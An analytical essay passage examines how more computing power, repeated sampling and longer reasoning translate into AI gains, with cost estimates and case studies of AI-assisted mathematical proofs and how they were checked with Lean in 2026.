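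No single agent had to remember 11 days of work, because the information it needed was stored in the guide, the code and the lists of errors. The agents had to do a lot of rereading as a result. They read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, a ratio of 113 to 1. At Anthropic's public prices, the tokens would have cost about $165,000.

The tests also missed some mistakes. Sumner counted 19 bugs that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release versions, so the code worked only in the test version.

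Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year, which makes the port about 33 times faster. But Anthropic first included the new version in its coding tool on 17 June, 45 days after the work began, and Willison later found evidence of it in his own copy of the tool. If Sumner's estimate includes the time needed to get the new version ready for customers, the agents were about eight times faster.

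## What more computing power has bought

Better chips and bigger budgets let a machine search further ahead, train for longer or run as more copies. How much this helps with open problems depends on how reliably more computing improves results. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examined decades of records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. In all five, steady improvement went together with exponential growth in computing, so each further step took several times as much computing as the one before.

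### Five fields over several decades

For chess programs, Thompson and colleagues counted the positions examined per second, and for Go programs the calculations per second. For weather, they compared the capacity of the US weather agency's computers with the errors in its temperature forecasts. For proteins, they used results from a regular prediction contest. For oil, they compared the power of BP's supercomputers with the share of its exploratory offshore wells that were not dry. They then fitted a straight line to each set of records:

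performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

The logarithm rises by 1 whenever compute grows tenfold, so b is the gain from each tenfold increase. A thousandfold increase brings only three times that gain.

| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing | Variation explained | Yearly growth in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 95% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 51% |
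| Protein structures | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| BP's exploratory wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

A chess player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80 percent against them. Doubling the computing power adds about 73 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 60 percent.

The average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The error shrinks by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing, which takes about five and a half years at a growth rate of 51 percent a year. Removing another full degree would take about a thousand times as much computing, or about 17 years of growth at that rate.

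Chess shows why the amount of computing needed rises so steeply. If each player has ten possible moves on each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how the blocks affect one another. Halving the length, width and height of every block gives eight times as many blocks.

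For decades, falling chip prices made much of the growth in computing power affordable. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow if chips stop getting cheaper so quickly, because equal improvements would then require exponentially more money.

### What the records can't separate

Computing explains 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings, which means that ratings and computing rose so closely together that one predicts the other well. It doesn't mean that computing caused 88 percent of the improvement, because anything else that grew steadily over the same decades, such as the number of programmers or the quality of weather satellites, might fit nearly as well.

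Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using changes from one record to the next. In Go, the gain from ten times the computing power remained similar, at 209 points. In chess, it fell from 242 points to 93, and computing power explained only 3 percent of the variation. In weather prediction, they found a clear effect on forecasts three days ahead but not four to seven days ahead. Comparing successive records is a demanding test because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

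They rely mainly on engineers' own experiments to show cause and effect. For example, the weather agency can give a test forecast two hours of computing instead of the usual one and check whether it becomes more accurate. Such tests show that computing helps, but not how much of the historical improvement it produced.

Better methods account for some of the improvement. According to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. IBM's Deep Blue had to examine 200 million positions a second to beat him. Yet the chess analysis attributes only 12 percent of the variation to factors other than computing, because better methods and faster machines arrived together. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that computing's share includes the changes in method needed to use the added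 computing power.

Tests by the Rosetta@home project, described in an appendix, give a rough check of how much computing alone improves protein predictions. The project ran the same prediction method with different amounts of computing. The regression coefficients imply that ten times the computing improved the score by less than one point out of 100, though the accompanying text puts the improvement at 3 to 8 percent. Across different methods, ten times the computing went with a gain of 6.7 points. If the coefficients are right, most of that gain came from better methods that also used more computing. The 6.7-point estimate is uncertain because only five publications reported how much computing they had used.

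The oil estimate is also fragile, because Thompson and colleagues had data on four companies but trusted only BP's. They estimate that finding oil with a given amount of computing became 14 percentage points harder every year. By their figures, BP's computing would have had to grow about 2.1-fold a year to maintain its success rate, but it grew only 1.7-fold.

It may not be possible to separate the gains due to computing power from those due to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of AI training methods that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, and all the others together contributed only about 2.6. A laboratory with small computers would have gained little from most of these improvements, even if it had known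 about all of them.

### The argument from computational complexity

Some critics draw on computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. They think steep growth in this work will limit intelligence in general. If the work doubles with every added item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time, because 2^10 is about 1,000. A computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more.

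The writer Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to AI systems that design their successors. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as they are. The new AI would have about 70 percent of its designer's intelligence, so Naam concluded that AI wouldn't improve itself in a sudden runaway.

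In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern sets out the broader argument in steps.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to do belong to these very difficult classes.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except in small cases.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term effects.
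6. AI will therefore have only small effects, however intelligent it becomes.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but rejects the premises. The proofs behind the first premise usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while most practical problems are easier or need only a good approximation. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a very difficult problem, but researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

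Gwern disputes the third premise, pointing out that complexity theory doesn't account for how fast a particular machine is, and that an AI can also use more machines. Chess and Go are also very difficult by the standards of complexity theory, but programs play both far better than people. As for Naam's example, an AI could copy itself, and the copy would be exactly as intelligent as the original.

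Gwern also argues that small advantages add up. Based on 2016 ratings, the chess program Komodo would have scored about 94 percent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

The reply refutes the claim of a general limit, but some of it applies poorly to discovery, because a chess program only has to beat its opponent, while a researcher has to solve the problem itself. An incomplete proof doesn't establish its result, and an approximation isn't enough when the question requires an exact answer. Gwern concludes that anyone who wants to set limits on AI needs detailed measurements of what additional computing achieves. The measurements by Thompson and colleagues show gains that continued for decades, though each gain required more computing than the one before.

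### Spending on training or on inference

Developers can use computing power for training, which improves every later answer, or for inference, which improves only the current one. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much inference extra training can replace. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells, and he varied how much the networks searched before each move. On the largest board, networks given ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

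Jones also found that a player with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The odds are the same if one player draws 200 random numbers, the other draws 100 and the highest number wins, because each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest. Jones suggested that more computing power might work like drawing more strategies from a pool, but he accepted that the match could be a coincidence.

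The rate at which training can replace inference matters because a developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. If a company raises its training budget from $10,000 to $100,000 and the cost of an answer falls from $15 to $1, the extra training pays for itself after about 6,400 answers. Someone who wants to solve a single open problem would usually do better to spend the money on inference, if the model can solve it at all. Jones's ratio comes from small networks playing one game, so it may not hold for language models.

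Developers can also use inference to improve training. AlphaZero, for example, learned from the results of its own searches. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes this from adding inference during everyday use, which reduces the number of copies of a model that can run at once. If each copy uses a hundred times as much computing power, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

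### Trying the same problem many times

The simplest way to spend more on inference is to let a model try a problem repeatedly. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows how many tries this takes.

| Chance per try (p) | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 90% chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
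|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models many tries at each problem in several kinds of task. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, one model solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one try each and 56 percent with 250 tries. The best single-try system at the time solved 43 percent. Across the study's tasks and models, the share of problems solved by at least one try often rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tries, much like the gains in weather forecasting and chess.

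If the model's chance of solving a problem on each try had been 15.9 percent for every problem, 27 tries would have solved 99 percent of them. It still failed on 44 percent after 250 tries, so its chances must have varied widely from problem to problem. With a 1 percent chance per try, a model has about an 8 percent chance of failing 250 times in a row, so the model's chance on most of the unsolved problems was probably below 1 percent. We can't tell from the failures whether it was 0.1 percent, in which case more tries would eventually help, or zero. The tries also aren't fully independent, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses.

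A high chance that at least one of many tries is right is useful only if someone can tell which one. Brown and colleagues report that more tries lead directly to better results in fields such as programming and formal proofs, where software can check the answers. If each try has a 1 percent chance of being right, 230 tries produce about two correct answers and 228 wrong ones. Choosing the most frequent answer won't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

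Even a good checker may accept too many wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Of the 230 tries, it will accept about two correct answers and two wrong ones, so about half of the accepted solutions will be false. As p falls, that proportion rises, so reliable checking matters most on the hardest problems.

### What longer reasoning adds

A model can also spend more computing power on a single try by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord estimated how much this contributed to Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. He compared it with an earlier model that he assumed to be its starting point, and divided the improvement on three tests into a gain at the same answer length, which he attributed to reinforcement learning, and a further gain from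 longer answers.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the model used up to 30 times as many tokens, so an answer cost up to 30 times as much. The two kinds of gain are less separate than the table suggests, because the earlier model couldn't make good use of such long reasoning until it was trained with reinforcement learning.

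*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the gains from using more computing power for inference and for reinforcement learning. In charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1, 100 times as much inference raised the score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

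Companies could at first expand reinforcement learning cheaply because it began as about one percent of the cost of training. Ord estimated that by October 2025 they had increased it roughly a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. Ord calculated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take another millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

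The millionfold figure is uncertain. Ord, citing Jones and Epoch AI, assumed that 100 times as much training is worth about 1,000 times as much inference. Jones's own ratio implies 225 times as much (15 × 15), which would reduce the millionfold increase to about 50,000-fold. Even that increase would be far too expensive at present prices.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also questions the estimate for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts had few data points and no numbers on the computing axis, and better training methods can change the returns. In one study, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each tenfold increase in computing, though on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's training. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. In the formula for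 repeated tries, this means training can raise p from zero, which more tries of the same kind can't do.

### Serial thinking and parallel tries

Repeated tries and longer reasoning can use the same amount of computing but take very different amounts of time. At the 91 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for one model in 2026, a single chain of a million tokens takes about three hours. A hundred tries of 10,000 tokens each use the same total but take less than two minutes if they all run at once. Adding chips allows more tries but doesn't make any one of them faster. A chain finishes sooner only if each token is generated faster, because every token depends on the ones before it.

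Longer reasoning is worth the extra time when early results help with later steps. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model has a 50 percent chance of getting each one right. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds once in 1,024 times, so the model needs about 710 attempts, or 7,100 steps, for an even chance of success. If it can check each step before moving on, it needs about two tries per step, or 20 in all. Parallel attempts that each start from scratch can't reduce the number of steps this way.

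Some problems allow a mixture of parallel and sequential work. Several copies can try the same step of the proof at once and continue from the first correct result. With ten thousand copies, at least one would almost certainly complete each step on the first try, but the proof would still take ten rounds because its ten steps have to be done in order.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year before November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. More agents can therefore work at once, but individual agents don't necessarily reason 4.6 times faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so users may also have to wait.

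### Falling prices and rising bills

The total cost of running an AI agent on a task is not very informative by itself, because longer tasks take people more time too. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord therefore divided this cost by the hours a person would need for the same task. He read the costs from a chart of METR's results.

| Worker | Point of comparison | Cost per hour of human work |
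|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Lowest rate | $120 |
| Grok 4 | At its cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Where its results level off | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | At its cheapest | $40 |
| o3 | 90-minute tasks | $350 |

The first dollars spent on a task help the most. As an agent nears its limit, even a large increase in spending only slightly lengthens the tasks it can complete. Using OpenAI's o3 on a 90-minute task cost about $525, and the model failed half the time. Ord warns that the OpenAI prices were probably too high, because METR had estimated them from an older model. He also had data on only a few models, so the evidence that hourly costs rise as tasks get longer is moderate.

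Once a model has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only to about a third in eight months, a rate that would bring it to about a fifth in a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year.

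In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same range in a large collection of prices for running AI tests. After allowing for cheaper chips and stronger competition, they estimated that better methods cut prices about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for that estimate, so it is quite uncertain. Epoch AI has also reported price falls of 9 to 900 times a year, but now considers those data poor evidence because they leave out reasoning models.

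Ord's case is compatible with the evidence on falling prices, because they concern different purchases. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of any fixed level of performance fell. A company that needs last year's level of skill therefore pays much less, while someone working on a problem that only the newest model might solve pays more. The price of a given level of performance may also have fallen less in practice than on tests, because companies often train small, cheap models on the answers of larger ones, and such models tend to do better on tests than on other work.

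A high price matters less for an open problem than for everyday work because, as Tom Cunningham points out in an online comment, people can save and reuse the result of expensive reasoning or train the next model on it. If a model's solution to a problem would cost a thousand times what anyone would pay today, a five- to tenfold fall in price each year would make it affordable in three to four and a half years. If the model can't solve the problem at any price, cheaper computing won't help until someone improves the training or the method.

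## Mathematics, where a computer can both search and check

Mathematics is the field where fast machines have the best chance of solving open problems sooner than people would, because a computer can represent the problem, search for a solution and often check it. As DeBardeleben points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), the result of one attempt can then feed straight into the next. A low success rate is also tolerable when a dependable checker can reject the failures.

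Some problems require finding an object, such as a shorter procedure or a larger network, and a program can test any candidate directly. Others require a proof that something holds in infinitely many cases, so the checker has to follow an argument.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, searches for objects that a program can score. It works in a loop.

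1. A language model proposes changes to a computer program that tries to solve the problem.
2. An evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
3. AlphaEvolve keeps the programs with the best scores.
4. The language model proposes changes to these programs, and the cycle repeats.

The model's weights stay the same throughout, so only the collection of programs improves.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two matrices, in this case square tables of numbers. For four-by-four tables, the school method takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Dividing four-by-four tables into quarters and using his method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.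 A computer can confirm the procedure by multiplying out its formulas and comparing them with the 16 correct entries.

Saving one multiplication in 49 is a reduction of about 2 percent. The saving grows on larger tables, because each entry can itself be a table, and the procedure can be used again to multiply those smaller tables. A table with 4,096 rows allows six rounds, and (48/49)^6 is about 0.88, so the new procedure needs about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

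DeBardeleben calls this the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years. Whether it was the first procedure with 48 multiplications depends on what the procedure has to do. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a method for ordinary numbers that rests on this identity:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

With Winograd's identity, each entry of the answer needs two new multiplications instead of four, which makes 32. The products a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ each depend on a single row or column, so 16 such products are enough for the whole table, and the total is 48. But the identity holds only if a × b equals b × a, which is true for numbers but not for tables, so Winograd's method can't work on tables of tables. AlphaEvolve's method can, which makes it an advance on Strassen's, though a smaller one than the 56-year gap suggests.

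### Records in the degree–diameter table

A public table of network records gives a rough idea of how fast such searches now progress. The degree–diameter problem is to find the most points a network can have if no point has more than d links and any two points are at most k steps apart. If d is 3 and k is 2, the limit is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points, because a point has at most three neighbours and each of those leads to at most two more. A network with 10 points is known. For most other combinations of d and k, nobody knows the largest possible network, so the table lists the largest found so far for each of 126 combinations.

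According to DeBardeleben, the table's log lists 192 record replacements between January and 7 October 2026, affecting 80 of the 126 combinations. Those 80 combinations averaged 2.4 replacements each, so many records lasted only months. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but he warns that the log doesn't show that AI caused it and that earlier reporting was incomplete. A network with one extra point counts the same as one twice the size. A new record shows that a larger network exists, but not that it is the largest possible.

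### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a programming language in which they write out definitions, a statement and every step of its proof. A small part of the software, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the basic axioms of logic or from results it has already accepted. The kernel could contain a mistake, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same mistake is unlikely to occur in all of them.

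People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean can also correct a mistake along the way, so Lean may accept the translation even though the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

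### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The problem's official description lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle it.

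On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) gives the exact theorem. For every viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting in a limited region, that sets a resting fluid in motion so that its energy stays finite but its top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. The theorem doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which is the subject of statements A and B.

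On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few others. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a question about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed the best ideas from each group to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. It found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

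The agents finished quickly because they worked in parallel. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. A single agent would have needed 45 years to write them at 91 tokens a second, the rate Artificial Analysis measured for another model. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same average price per token, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost $6.5 million.

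The agents also started from recent human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation and his work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. The two men layered infinitely many harmless flows into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force, and the missing step was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. The 88 hours therefore followed about five years of work on this approach, most of it without AI.

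Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using AI on the same approach. By 22 August, after a year of mostly slow progress, they had a Lean-checked proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with its products. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

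Lean's acceptance is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't establish that the written proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues found that the written proof doesn't match the Lean version. In one step, the written proof controls the derivatives of a solution using four additional derivatives of the source, while the Lean version needs five. In another, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They say the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other, but they don't claim it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

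On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up without any outside force. Soon afterwards, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed the claim and that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate the proof depends on.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups, each with a main result and any consequences or alternative proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation. Most results came from one fixed procedure, though some of the most prominent were exceptions. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro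 thinking.

The 372 published groups equal about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant and one group may cover more than one problem. The three-hour figure also applies only to the published results. If all 4,000 problems took as long, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each published group. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked OpenAI to release the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

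It is also unclear who chose the problems. Some were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed these itself. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company also didn't publish its prompts, though an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to do so.

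About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company estimate that about half were released without full verification, so OpenAI may have counted some results without a Lean proof as verified by other means. One day after the release, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI says it found these faults in its own review. The three withdrawals are 0.4 percent of the release, but a day is far too short to find most errors in hundreds of technical papers.

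Outside mathematicians' assessments of the collection vary widely. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing "AI slop", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that some of the results were already known.

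Originality had been a problem before. In August OpenAI released ten results from an earlier model and said nobody had made progress on the main questions for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A computer can check that a proof is valid much more easily than a person can find out whether part of it is already in the literature.

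### Open problems on a fixed budget

A company that publishes its successes can choose which ones to show. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős is a more controlled test because it uses a set list of 68 open problems, drawn from the hundreds posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems solved two (3 percent) within a fixed budget, and reportedly five (7 percent) across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total. If the fixed-budget runs were a small part of that total, each of the three additional solutions cost about $73,000.

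The cost of finding a solution varies from problem to problem. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find its ten August solutions would cost about $2,000 at public prices, thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

| Problems | Solved | Cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten August results | 10 | about $2,000 | $200 |
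| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 5 | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | 1 | about $6.5 million | $6.5 million |

The Erdős figure includes the attempts that failed, while the August figure appears to cover only problems that the model solved. For Navier–Stokes, adding the work on the other problems would raise the cost to $15 million. A low price for a published solution is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to solve a problem that somebody else has chosen. As with repeated tries in general, a bigger budget may not help with the remaining 63 Erdős problems.

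### Proofs that nobody fully understands

The most famous result so far came on 20 November, when the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it returns zero), apart from a known and harmless set, have a real part of exactly one half. The zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from the usual estimate.

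Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to finish. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks.

1. The statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and specialists had examined it carefully.
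2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two separate programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted it.

The proof also confirms one of OpenAI's October claims, whether or not OpenAI's own argument for it is sound. The claim, made in one manuscript, is that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. This follows at once if the real part is always one half. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved the 7/8 bound would get an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

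Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked together for about six weeks. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, which Alpöge admits he doesn't yet fully understand. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers a prize.

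OpenAI's work on the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium problem, also shows that checking a proof is different from understanding it. In October the company announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. On 10 November five outside physicists said they were satisfied after checking that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

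The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the main obstacle was that too few people were able and willing to carry out a long, complicated programme, and copies of a model can make up for that shortage. The second half of the problem, about the masses of the particles the theory predicts, remains open. Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for it and guesses that a solution is far off.

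### When answers are plentiful

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that once machines can readily produce hypotheses and analyses, scientific progress depends on choosing worthwhile questions, getting access to the physical world, establishing which claims the evidence supports and having institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about experiments in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, though they expect faster progress in fields whose results a computer can verify. In mathematics, choosing questions and validating answers matter most.

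He himself raises the objection that choosing and validating both involve reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier too. He answers that reasoning can't supply some things, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority to accept a risk. This answer is persuasive for a laboratory but much weaker for mathematics, where a proof needs no measurement. GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof in less than a fifth of the time the search took. The backlog of October manuscripts without Lean proofs may therefore shrink as models get better at formalising, even if no more mathematicians join in. But nobody can read the proofs for their ideas faster than they can learn.

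AI has so far helped less with choosing questions. DeBardeleben describes a system that linked scientific concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it still found new connections, but the new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point. In another study, an automatic method of ranking hypotheses did better than asking a language model to judge them, but was still far from reliable. The hypotheses in that study had also already been published, so people had already made the difficult first selection.

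Most of the celebrated results answer questions that people had already identified as important. The Clay Institute had stated the Navier–Stokes, Riemann and Yang–Mills problems precisely, and their fame guided the companies' spending. OpenAI's timing also depended on other people, since it began after hearing that somebody else had succeeded. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), warns that researchers may now stop sharing promising directions, because even a rumour can prompt a huge AI effort on a problem. If that happens, faster solving could leave fewer good questions in public view.

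A fruitful problem is valuable partly for the methods and further questions that people find while working on it, and a checker can't score these. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, which an OpenAI model found in May, has led to further work, so a machine's answer can also open up new questions. If the model really did pose some of the October problems itself, they are a first test of whether it can find fruitful problems too. Mathematicians can judge that only by whether others use the results, and Buzzard expects that even accepting the results will take time.

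## Protein structures and new medicines

In biology, the search for an answer can become very fast while checking it stays slow. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but only an experiment can show whether a drug helps a patient.

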